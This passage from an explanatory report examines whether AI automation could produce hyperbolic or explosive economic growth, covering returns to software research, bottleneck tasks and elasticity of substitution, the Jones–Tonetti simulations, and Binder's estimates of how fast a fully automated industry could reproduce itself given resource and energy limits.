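The total passes one when automation reaches about 13.3% everywhere, a surprisingly low threshold. Two thirds of the total comes from hardware research. The return of five for hardware research reflects the history of the chip industry, where efficiency doubled about every 18 months while the research workforce grew only a fifth as fast. Trammell and Korinek point out that this calculation attributes all of the progress to the industry's own researchers. If chipmakers also benefited from discoveries in other fields,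 the true return is lower. At a return of 2.5, the threshold for equal automation everywhere rises from about 13% to 20%.

Share of spending is a better guide to f than a count of tasks. Cunningham and colleagues show that when a firm minimizes its costs, the strength of an input equals its share of spending. For the accounting office in the first section, f would be 25%, even though AI performs 70% of the tasks. A survey finding that workers use AI for 13% of their tasks therefore doesn't show that the economy is near the threshold.

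### From the condition to a date

The simulation by Davidson and colleagues reaches a singularity within six years with software research fully automated and 5% automation elsewhere. The abstract reports this result, and people are likely to quote it as a forecast. But the simulation starts with a single sudden jump in automation and uses investment rates of 41% and 25% of output, and Davidson and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic. The slower calibration in Appendix C is a better basis for a forecast.

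They also simulate equal automation in every sector. The singularity comes after 16 years if machines do 15% of tasks and after 9 years if they do 20%. (The main text of the May version has these two the wrong way round. The notes to the figure are correct, as more automation should bring the date closer.)

In these results, the total alone doesn't determine the date. Automating 20% everywhere gives a total of 1.51 and takes nine years, while automating all software research and 5% elsewhere gives a total of only 1.33 but takes six years. This is probably because software starts out improving much faster than the other technologies, and full automation also gives software research a large immediate boost.

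The sudden jump in automation probably makes a large difference to when the singularity arrives. Suppose, for illustration, that automation instead rises by two percentage points a year in every sector. It passes the 13.3% threshold in year seven and reaches 20% in year ten. If automation then stops rising and the economy takes another nine years to reach the singularity, as in the simulation, the singularity comes in year 19. It would actually come somewhat earlier, because growth would already be accelerating from year seven. Even so, most of the wait would depend on how fast automation spreads, which the condition takes as given.

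A singularity in the equations may also have little effect on GDP until very late. If machines do only 5% of the tasks in production and other research, doubling machine labour raises output by at most 0.08 of a doubling, so machine labour would have to grow more than 8,000-fold before automation doubled output. Most of the extra output would arrive shortly before the singularity, where the equations are least reliable.

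If production and research outside software are not automated at all, even runaway improvement in software would leave output almost unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues consider a similar possibility, in which AI keeps getting better at optimizing algorithms but not at the broader work the economy pays for. A forecaster who finds a total above one should therefore check that the loops include output.

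Ord also cautions that the usual equations treat feedback as continuous, even though each round of the loop takes time, such as the time to train a new model or build a chip factory. If each round takes at least some fixed time, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it can't reach infinity by any finite date. A true singularity requires the time per round to shrink towards zero. The economy could still grow extremely fast for several years, but it would fall behind the hyperbola once rounds could get no shorter.

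The sum also leaves out bottleneck tasks. In an extension, Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if automation advances fast enough.

### How uncertain the returns to software research are

Full automation of software research gives a total of exactly one only because the calibration sets the return to software research at one. With 5% automation elsewhere, the other sectors contribute 0.33, so that return must exceed 0.67 for growth to be hyperbolic.

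The usual way to estimate the return is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 study, which found that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard fell by two thirds a year, meaning that efficiency tripled annually. Staff numbers and computing power for experiments also roughly tripled, so the return is about one.

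Estimates of the annual gain in efficiency from other studies range from 1.5 times, for small models, to 10 times. If research effort still triples each year, those figures imply returns of 0.4 and 2.1. The growth of research effort is also uncertain. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing that went to internal use of AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but nobody outside the company knows how much that added to total effort.

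*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) measures how quickly AI models become more efficient to run, rather than to train. This is arguably the better measure, because running efficiency determines how many automated researchers a given stock of chips can support. Tadepalli pools this estimate with three based on training and obtains a return of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

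Tadepalli also lists estimates by Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025), and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025). The last column of the table puts each range into the four-sector condition, with software research fully automated and 5% automation elsewhere.

| Field | Return to software research | Range | Total in the four-sector condition |
|---|---|---|---|
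| Computer chess (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 0.86–1.45 |
| AI models, mainly running costs (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.78–2.85 |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.73–3.93 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 1.06–2.42 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 1.40–3.54 |

All five central estimates are above 0.67, but three of the five ranges extend below it, so the evidence favours hyperbolic growth in this case, but not strongly. If only software research is automated, the required return is one and the evidence is much more evenly balanced.

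Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations of that situation, with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. For progress to accelerate in this model, AI must also learn to do new kinds of research tasks quickly enough. Progress accelerated in 49% of the simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The most useful new evidence would be better data on how fast efficiency is improving, which alone would remove about 45% of the uncertainty. Progress accelerated in 85% of the simulations in the top fifth for efficiency growth and in none of those in the bottom fifth.

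These estimates concern a future in which AI does all or a growing share of the research. Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how strong the loop is already. They measure AI systems on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point raised research productivity by 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said AI had made them about four times as productive. If AI gave them no benefit in February 2025, the gain is about 9% per point, which is below the 15% threshold.

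That corresponds to a loop of about 0.56, below the value of 1 that acceleration requires. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, which would make the loop even weaker. They also think the gain per point has been rising, so the latest value may be higher than the average over this period.

Even a precise estimate of the return would leave the speed of progress uncertain, and the dates a model implies could still vary widely. The return is a ratio of two quantities: how much faster research goes when more researchers work at the same time, and how quickly ideas become harder to find. Historical data constrain the ratio much more tightly than either quantity. Suppose the return is one and research effort suddenly rises a thousandfold. If both quantities are 0.5, progress at first becomes about 32 times faster. If both are 0.05, it becomes only 1.4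 times faster, perhaps because experiments must run in sequence and extra researchers have little to do while they wait.

Some economists argue that research has a maximum speed, however many researchers take part. Automation would then bring growth closer to its maximum but could not make it explosive through research alone. Others argue that if AI speeds up invention, companies will have less reason to invest in it, because each invention makes a profit only until a better one appears. In one model by Aghion and colleagues, as Trammell and Korinek describe it, partly automating research lowers growth for this reason.

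Trammell and Korinek note that crowding may be less of a problem for AI than for human researchers. Adding human effort means adding separate brains that communicate slowly, whereas extra computing power can go into larger systems that work as one. We can't estimate how much this would help from past research, because nearly all of it relied on people.

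## Testing whether bottleneck tasks hold growth back

The calculations in the previous section take the machines' share of the work as given. If every task is essential, that share shrinks as machines multiply, because spending shifts to whatever is still scarce. An essential task that improves slowly and so limits total output is called a bottleneck task, or "weak link". Conversable Economist illustrates this with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather made its rubber seals, called O-rings, brittle. Good parts elsewhere could not make up for a bad seal. The accident partly inspired Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" theory of economic development.

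Much of the disagreement about growth after automation is about bottlenecks. The experts surveyed in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the split largely to economists' belief that bottleneck tasks, or "weak links", hold growth back.

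### What infinite productivity in some tasks is worth

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out an extreme case. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at some tasks, while the output of every other task stays the same. Total output then rises by the factor

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where s is the automated tasks' share of costs and σ (the Greek letter sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The exponent reflects how well plentiful tasks make up for scarce ones. It is 0.43 when σ is 0.3, 1 when σ is 0.5, and 3 when σ is 0.75. As σ approaches one, the exponent goes to infinity and so does output, because no task is essential any more.

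For software, which is 2% of GDP, the formula gives an output gain of about 1% at σ = 0.3 and 2% at σ = 0.5. Jones and Tonetti also consider all cognitive labour, which they put at a third of GDP. At σ = 0.3, infinite productivity in that third raises output by only 19%. Charles Jones's calculation in the first section, where AI automates half of all inputs, also gives 19%, which matches the formula at σ = 0.2. At σ = 0.5, automating half of all inputs would double output.

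The formula assumes that when infinitely productive machines take over tasks, none of the people and equipment that used to do those tasks move to other work. If they all moved and were as productive as those already there, the exponent would be 1/(1 − σ) instead. The gain from automating a third of the economy at σ = 0.3 would then be 79%. Spread over ten years, that adds about 6% a year to growth, compared with 1.8% for the original formula. The truth probably lies between the two, since people need time to move into a different occupation.

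| How many times output rises | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of costs) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| A third of costs | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| A third, and freed workers and equipment move | 1.8 | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| 95% of costs | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |
| 95%, and freed workers and equipment move | 72 | 400 | 160,000 |

The bottom rows show how much the results depend on σ and on whether people can change jobs. But in every case, output stays finite as long as people still do some essential task.

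### How easily tasks substitute for one another

Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. They cite a 2022 review by Gechert and colleagues that found a mean of 0.3 for the elasticity between capital and labour, and individual studies that found values from 0.4 to 0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be lower than any of these figures, because firms also respond to higher wages by handing whole tasks over to machines, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks themselves are.

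At σ = 0.7, the top of that range, infinite productivity in a third of the economy would raise output almost 160%, even if nobody changed jobs. The estimates also come from ordinary changes in wages and prices, so they may be a poor guide to an economy where some tasks cost almost nothing and firms have had years to redesign their products around those tasks.

Jones and Tonetti's other evidence is the income that businesses earn from computers. Chips have about 50 million times more transistors than in the 1970s, yet computers' share of income in US private business fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently. An elasticity below one predicts a falling share.

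The size of the fall is harder to explain with a low elasticity alone. At σ = 0.3 and with fixed uses for computers, a tenfold rise in computing relative to total output would cut the share by a factor of about 200. The actual share fell by less than a third, even though computing power grew far more than tenfold. Computers must have spread to new tasks almost fast enough to offset their falling price. The figure therefore supports the claims that tasks are hard to substitute for one another and that automation can nearly keep pace with falling prices.

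### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967 the economist William Baumol described how wages in work that automation is slow to improve still rise along with wages elsewhere. The products of that work therefore become relatively more expensive and absorb more of total spending. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), an essay sceptical of sustained 30% growth, gives the example of televisions, which have become cheap while health care and child care have become more expensive. As spending shifts to these more expensive products, growth in the whole economy falls towards the pace of its slowest essential parts.

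In an invented example, an economy has two tasks that each account for half of spending. Output of the automated task grows by 20% a year and output of the human task by 1%, so total output at first grows by 10.5%. If the elasticity of substitution between the tasks (σ) is 0.5, the automated task's share of spending falls to 15% after ten years and 3% after twenty. Total growth falls to 3.9% and then 1.6%, even though output of the automated task still grows by 20% a year.

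A forecaster who extrapolated the first few years would be badly wrong. But the example keeps the list of automated tasks fixed for twenty years, whereas historically the list has grown.

### How much past growth depended on automating new tasks

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much new automation has contributed to US productivity growth since 1950. They used total factor productivity, whose growth is output growth minus the part due to more capital and more or better-educated labour. It grew by 1.2% a year in private business between 1950 and 2023.

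In their model, a firm gives a task to machines when machines become cheaper than people. At that moment both cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, because the task now improves at the speed of machines. Productivity growth is therefore

general improvement + machines' share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

where general improvement includes the rate at which people get better at their tasks. For private business, the three numbers are −0.1%, 0.35 and 3.6 percentage points a year, which together give about 1.2%.

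They then ask what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast but had taken on no new tasks after 1950. Baumol's cost disease would have cut the machines' share of income almost to zero by 2023, compared with the actual 42%. At least 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared. In car manufacturing, with automation frozen in 1987, the loss is 57%, and in the computer industry it is 20%.

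The automation estimates behind these results come from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, because no statistical agency records which tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti asked it to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how automated each one was at different dates. It estimated that machines did about 33% of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, which means they took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

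In the January 2026 version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called this the key "weak link" in their results. If the true rate of automation is half of ChatGPT's estimate, the machines' advantage over people falls from at least 3.6 points a year to at least 0.1. General improvement could then account for nearly all productivity growth. Jones and Tonetti don't report the loss from frozen automation in that case, but by their formula the minimum loss would be only a few percent of productivity growth, not 87%. It is reasonable to conclude that new automation mattered a great deal, but the 87% figure depends on the accuracy of ChatGPT's estimates.

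### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti next add a research loop, in which part of output pays for research that improves machines, and better machines automate more tasks. They run the model from 2020 under two assumptions about how fast machines improve.

The first continues the pattern of private business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, according to their summary, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be at constant growth. (A 13% gain requires growth to reach about 2.6% by 2060, so the acceleration is slightly faster than the summary suggests. It is slow either way.)

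In the second simulation, machines in every sector improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always perform some essential tasks. This takes almost 40 years in the full simulation, compared with about 23 under the singularity formula from the first section, which ignores the time it takes to automate the last tasks.

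Actual growth did not jump to 4.2% in 2020. If such a jump came in 2026 instead, the same path would reach almost 10% growth around 2046. The figures also changed between versions. In May 2026, Jones presented a chart in which growth reaches 13.0% in the fast scenario. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post replying to a later version of the paper, gives 2040 as the date for that growth rate. These simulations are better for comparing assumptions than for predicting a growth rate.

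The feedback loop was also stronger in Jones and Tonetti's January version, where even the scenario based on past patterns had a loop total above one, the condition for hyperbolic growth. In March the total was 0.95, which leads to steady growth of 19% a year in the very long run, but the forecasts for the next few decades barely changed. Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula gives a total of about 0.57 with half the automation rate, which is too low for any lasting acceleration.

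They run each simulation in three forms: machines can never do 3% of tasks, machines eventually do all tasks, or the share of tasks done by humans shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. When past patterns continue, growth in the first form eventually falls towards 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve, and growth in the second explodes. But the paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

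If automation continues at its past pace, forecasters won't be able to tell from decades of GDP data whether permanent bottlenecks exist. Slow growth in 2040 would not rule out an explosion later, and a small acceleration would not make one likely. But someone forecasting the next ten or twenty years in this scenario doesn't need to know whether machines will ever be able to do the last 3% of tasks, because the speed of automation matters much more. In the fast scenario, the last few tasks become important within decades, so forecasters can't put off the question as easily.

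### The race between automation and bottlenecks

Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks won't hold growth back if automation is fast enough. In their four-sector condition from the previous section, the machines' share is a share of costs. It falls as machines become more plentiful, because the tasks they already do get cheaper, and it rises as machines take over new tasks. The feedback continues if the rise at least offsets the fall.

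The earlier threshold of about 13% automation in every sector shows how demanding this is. Suppose machines do 20% of the tasks in every sector and account for 20% of costs, which is above the threshold. If machine labour doubles relative to human labour and no new tasks become automated, the machines' cost share falls to 11% at σ = 0.5 and to under 5% at σ = 0.3, so one doubling is enough to stop the acceleration. To keep the share at 20% when σ is 0.5, machines must go from doing 20% of tasks to about 26% during that doubling, and to 33% during the next. As growth accelerates, automation has to speed up too, until machines do every task.

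Jones and Tonetti's equations give a simple way to turn this into a growth rate. As long as the machines' share of income is stable,

growth per person ≈ improvement of people + automation rate/(1 − σ)

where the automation rate is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With people improving by 0.5% a year and σ at 0.3, an automation rate of 4.2%, the historical figure for the computer industry, gives growth of 6.5%. Growth of 30% requires an automation rate of about 21%, or 15% if σ is 0.5.

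At an automation rate of 21% a year, only about a tenth of today's human tasks would still need people after ten years. A decade of explosive growth therefore requires automating nearly all tasks, including physical work, at five times the pace of the computer industry. This requirement is more concrete than a growth rate, so it is easier to assess. A moderate rise in automation is unlikely to be enough. Aghion and colleagues found that growth can stay steady as automation nears completion, if falling prices exactly offset the spread of machines to new tasks.

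Bayesian Investor accepts much of this reasoning but expects at least 30% growth by 2040. Bayesian Investor predicts that robots with the general abilities of a typical worker will arrive around 2030, and argues that the elasticity σ will stop mattering once people are no longer the bottleneck. That argument holds in Jones and Tonetti's model, which becomes the AK model once machines do every task, whatever the value of σ. Scarce energy or materials could still limit growth, although society can build more power stations.

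The forecast therefore depends mostly on robots. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or calming a confused patient with dementia at night. Bayesian Investor expects AI to beat people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires. The data can't yet settle this disagreement, because Jones and Tonetti's series end between 2017 and 2023, before general-purpose AI could have much effect on them. Still, machines can first succeed at a task long before they take over the work. Jones notes that self-driving cars completed the US defence research agency's desert race in 2005, more than twenty years ago.

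### Bottlenecks in research

Research has essential tasks too. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but as Jones points out, people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Experiments also need equipment, materials and time. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones applies this reasoning using cost shares, as Jones and Tonetti do, and suggests that bottlenecks may limit growth even when AI automates much of research.

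Under the infinite-automation formula, if AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for half of research costs, effective research effort rises by 35% at σ = 0.3 and doubles at σ = 0.5. With returns to research of one third, the economy-wide estimate from the previous section, technology eventually ends up 10% to 26% higher than it would otherwise have been. If the freed researchers and equipment moved to the remaining tasks, the technology gain at σ = 0.5 would be 59% instead of 26%. These are all one-time gains, so research can keep accelerating only if AI keeps taking over the remaining tasks.

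Jones and Tonetti's simulations assume that research uses the same mix of inputs as the rest of the economy, so machines take over research and production at the same speed. The simulations therefore don't test what happens if those speeds differ, which is one of the most important uncertainties in the forecast. If AI automated research much sooner, discoveries could speed up the automation of physical work, and growth would be faster than simulated. Growth would be slower than simulated if laboratories depended on people longer than factories did.

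### Checks for a forecaster

These checks work for a single industry, for research, or for a whole economy.

1. **List the tasks that people still do.** For each one, ask whether production would stop without it. High pay alone doesn't make a task essential. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that baristas in Washington, DC, earn several times the average wage in India, although machines can already pour coffee. Customers may want a person to serve them, but a robot factory doesn't need a barista to build another robot factory.

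2. **Estimate the remaining tasks' share of costs, not just their number.** Put the automated share into the formula with σ at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, once with freed workers staying idle and once with all of them moving. If the forecast changes from modest to explosive within that range, it depends on an elasticity that nobody knows precisely.

3. **Check whether that share is rising.** A rising share means that bottlenecks are winning. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but Jones reports that there are now more of them and that they earn more, because reading scans is only part of the job. For the US economy as a whole, the evidence points the other way. The labour share has fallen since 2000, whereas a tightening shortage of human work should have raised it. Market power and other forces also affect the labour share, so this is only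 weak evidence that automation is keeping up.

4. **Measure how fast machines are taking over what remains.** Divide the human tasks automated in a year by those left at the start, weighting them by cost where possible. A rate near 2% fits the historical pattern, and 4% matches the computer industry. A forecast of 30% growth needs something like 15% to 21%, sustained for years and extending to physical work. Impressive AI demonstrations don't count towards this rate until firms use the machines without a person doing the same task alongside them.

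## Estimating how fast automated industry could multiply

If machines took over nearly every task, including physical work, growth would depend on how quickly factories, power stations and robots could produce more of themselves. In the AK model, the number of machines each machine can build in a year determines this speed. Statistical agencies don't publish that number, but they do record what steel mills, machine shops and power stations buy and own, and a forecaster can work out the number from those records.

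### A two-industry example

An input-output table lists what each industry uses from every other industry. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. His 1945 projection of how much steel the United States would need in 1950 was right to within a couple of percentage points, according to Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026).

Here is an invented economy with only two industries, steel and machines.

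| | To make 1 tonne of steel | To make 1 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Steel used up | none | 5 tonnes |
| Machines occupied for a year | 1/20 | 1 |

Suppose there are 100 machines and 10% wear out each year. Twenty work in steel mills and make 400 tonnes of steel a year. The other 80 use all of it to build 80 new machines. The stock rises from 100 to 170 in the first year, and with the same split it keeps growing by 70% a year.

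No other split of the machines gives faster growth. Ten machines in the mills make only enough steel for 40 new machines. With 60 in the mills, the workshops can build only 40, and 1,000 tonnes of steel go unused. The 70% is this economy's maximum reinvestment rate, the fastest its physical capital can reproduce itself if all output is reinvested. John von Neumann showed how to find this rate for any number of industries.

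If the ore gets worse and each machine in the mills makes only half as much steel, the best split puts a third of the machines in the mills, and growth falls from 70% to 57%. Doubling the capital needed for one input therefore cuts growth by much less than half. The wrong mix of industries can slow growth more. An economy that starts with 60 machines in the mills grows by only 30% in its first year, because it has too few workshops.

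### The calculation for the United States

Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), made the same calculation with real data in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). The paper uses 2017 US tables covering 398 sectors, and figures for the buildings and equipment each sector owns and how fast they wear out. In its scenario, robots and computers replace all workers but production methods otherwise stay the same.

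How fast automated industry could multiply depends on how many hours a week factories run. At emergency utilization, plants run day and night, as in wartime, and stop only for maintenance and similar needs. Running all 168 hours of the week is a theoretical limit. Binder expects a robot economy to operate somewhere between the two. Each row of the table adds a correction to those above it and shows the resulting doubling time for the economy.

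| Doubling time in months | Today's utilization | Emergency utilization | Round the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Mining and drilling need twice the capital | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| New capital takes time to build | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| People consume part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

**Robots and computing.** A robot body costs $30,000 in this calculation and works almost continuously. At $30 an hour, it does about $260,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. A server and its share of a data centre cost $425,000 and supply the computing for about 130 workers. In the fastest-growing mix of industries, robot manufacturing is only 1.4% of output and data centres are 0.5%.

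The prices of robots and computing are both guesses. The computing price depends on an estimate of the human brain's processing power, and plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the doubling time at emergency utilization rises from 11 months to 18. Binder later understated this effect, writing that a tenfold increase "would not impact the growth rate significantly".

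80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* estimates that a humanoid robot costs about $100,000 today and that this will fall by 20% with each doubling of production, as it did for solar power. At that rate, a robot would cost $30,000 once production had risen about 40-fold. But the rate varies from 5% to 40% between industries, and at 5% a robot would still cost about $60,000 after production had risen a thousandfold.

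**Building time.** A half-built factory produces nothing, and the faster the economy grows, the more output it loses by waiting. Binder assumes that the average piece of equipment waits one month before it is useful and the average piece of a building waits six. Builders add materials gradually, so a six-month wait corresponds to about a year of construction. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Delays would have to be very long to prevent fast growth. Even with waits of six months for equipment and two years for buildings, the economy would double in about 18 months if there were no extra mining costs or consumption.

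**Consumption.** This is by far the largest correction. It uses a standard formula for how much a far-sighted planner would save:

growth rate = (g − ρ)/η

Here g is the maximum reinvestment rate, ρ (rho) measures impatience, and η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The published results fit a ρ of about 10% a year and an η of about 1.5. With these values, the planner reinvests a little over half of net output at emergency utilization. Estimates of η range from about 1 to 2, which would put the doubling time between 1.4 and 2.8 years.

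The United States now consumes about four fifths of what it produces, and most of its investment only replaces worn-out capital. Binder expects reinvestment to earn much higher returns once firms can build workers as well as factories, so that companies or countries that reinvest less fall behind. If two equal countries could each grow at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything they produce, and one did so while the other reinvested half, the first would produce more than twice as much as the second after two years.

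With consumption included, output grows by about 26% a year at today's utilization, just below the 30% threshold for explosive growth. It grows by about 38% at emergency utilization and 77% with round-the-clock use. The result also holds outside the United States. A coarser version of the calculation, which treats labour as free and makes no other corrections, gives doubling times of 1.0 to 1.8 years for 16 rich countries, with Germany the slowest. It leaves out Ireland and the United Kingdom because their data are distorted.

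All of these figures assume full automation, so they are not evidence that it will happen. An Effective Altruism Forum user who shared Fin Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". Binder argues that anyone who predicts slow growth is implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen. That is too strong, because low reinvestment, political resistance or expensive energy could keep growth below 30% even with full automation.

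### Copper, oil and electricity

The Foundation for American Innovation objects that producing 30 times as much GDP would take more of the resources we now use than the world has. This is a good objection for oil but a weak one for most metals.

Copper is probably the most important metal constraint. Nearly all of the roughly 800 million tonnes ever mined is still in use, so doubling the capital stock would take about that much again. Miners would have to use poorer ore. Today's ore is about 0.5% copper, and Binder estimates that this would fall to 0.37% for an economy twice today's size and 0.15% for one ten times as large. At 0.15%, each tonne of copper would need 3.3 times as much mining capital as it does now. Below about 0.1%, the copper is bound within ordinary rock, and extracting it takes at least a hundred times as much energy.

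Yet this hardly matters for growth, because copper mining is such a small part of the economy. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines all needed ten times as much capital, the maximum reinvestment rate at emergency utilization would fall only from 0.79 to 0.77 a year. Aluminium can also replace copper in most electrical uses. An aluminium cable needs a cross-section about 60% larger to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much.

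A tenfold rise in the capital needed for oil and gas would cut the rate from 0.79 to 0.41. Oil could also run out. Doubling the world's capital stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion remain. Growing the economy to five times its present size would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion. Natural gas could last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size, and coal much longer, but burning that much coal would be catastrophic for the climate.

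Switching to electricity avoids this limit but slows growth, because solar panels and batteries require more capital than fossil fuels do. At the costs projected for 2030, the maximum growth rate is 0.50 a year with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar power and four hours of battery storage, which is too little to run factories through the night.

The table above allows for only a small part of this slowdown, since its mining correction lowers the rate from 0.79 to 0.70 rather than 0.45. If building delays reduce the solar rate by the same proportion as in the table, and people consume according to the same formula, an all-solar economy grows by about 20% a year and doubles every 3.7 years. This rough calculation puts growth below 30%. A forecast of doubling in about two years therefore depends on fossil fuels for the first few doublings, better energy technology, or more reinvestment.

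### From today's economy to the fastest-growing one

The US economy is like the two-industry economy with too few workshops. Machinery is 1.1% of its output but would be 17% in the fastest-growing mix. Metals would rise from 0.6% to 6.7% and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%. Binder modelled the change with a simpler table of 71 sectors. In the model, a planner moves investment between sectors to reach that mix as soon as possible, while consumption stays at today's level.

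The model tracks energy output because everything needs energy and the energy sector is slow to expand. Production of machinery and metals doubles within months because it makes up such a small share of today's economy, while the power supply is already large and each new plant takes a lot of capital.

| Years until energy output reaches | Twice today's | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
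| Today's utilization | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Emergency utilization | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

These figures leave out building delays. With a half-year delay and half of GDP invested, the first doubling at emergency utilization takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3. With a one-year delay and 30% of GDP invested, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. If doublings continued every 2.3 years in the half-year case, energy output after ten years would be about 11 times today's. That averages 27% growth a year, below the 30% threshold, because the first doubling is slow.

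A simpler model shows which assumptions affect the timing most. Suppose investors put a share f of today's GDP into a fully automated industry every year, and this industry reinvests everything it makes. If it grows at the rate g and today's GDP is Y, its capital after T years is

(f × Y/g) × (e^(g × T) − 1)

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. The automated industry produces as much as the whole of today's economy once its capital reaches k × Y, where k is the capital-output ratio, the amount of capital behind each dollar of annual output. Total output has then doubled. Setting the two amounts of capital equal and solving for T gives

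T = (1/g) × ln(1 + g × k/f)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table assumes that k is 3.

| Share of GDP invested (f) | Years to double at g = 0.59 | Years to double at g = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 4.5 | 6.9 |
| 1% | 8.8 | 15.0 |
| 0.1% | 12.7 | 22.7 |

The United States invests about 13% of GDP in structures, equipment and housing, which is roughly the most that investors could divert. Halving f makes the automated industry half as large at every date, so it needs one more doubling to catch up, which takes 1.2 years at the faster rate, g = 0.59. Diverting only 0.1% of GDP, 130 times less, would add about eight years at that rate. Cautious investors would therefore delay rapid growth by a few years without preventing it. A lower g matters more because it slows every doubling.

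The formula assumes that, from the start, the automated industry can make everything it needs. If it still depends on human workers for some part, it can grow only as fast as they can supply that part.

### Comparing the robot numbers

By year four, the transition model has more than 20 million robots, and by year eight it has hundreds of millions at emergency utilization. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI by Denain and Rivière (2026), provides a separate check on the early years. They estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. They then suppose that robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and that demand for them becomes enormous.

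New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, although US carmakers could convert existing plants in six to ten months. The scarcest components are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The current supply of the scarcest types would be enough for about 500,000 humanoid robots a year if it all went to them. Making reducers does not require clean rooms, as making chips does, so manufacturers could expand production fairly quickly.

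Denain and Rivière conclude that by the end of 2030 production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million is plausible, while more than 15 million would require unusually good luck. If production doubles every year, the plausible range implies about 14 to 29 million robots in use by the end of 2031, four years after demand takes off. The clearly achievable range implies only 4 to 9 million. The model's 20 million is therefore believable but somewhat optimistic. The estimate assumes that people run the factories, so production could grow faster if robots helped to build other robots. Because the estimate covers only three years, it can't confirm the hundreds of millions by year eight.

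Past emergencies show that production of complex goods can grow this fast for several years. US output of fighter planes was growing by 25% a year before the Second World War and then nearly tripled each year during it. Synthetic rubber production grew even faster from almost nothing, but building the industry still took four years with the full backing of the US government.

### Other production methods and Forethought's three stages

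If production methods stay fixed and reinvestment is at its maximum rate, growth is exponential, as in the AK model. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* looks for ways to speed up this growth using only methods that already exist or that industry has used before.

Today's production methods use a lot of capital to save labour. Robots would make labour cheap, and capital would become the scarce input. A robot economy would not need offices, lunchrooms or payroll departments, and it could use lighter machines that wear out sooner. If the economy doubles every year, it becomes about a billion times larger over the life of a 30-year machine, so a machine's output in its first year or two matters far more than its durability.

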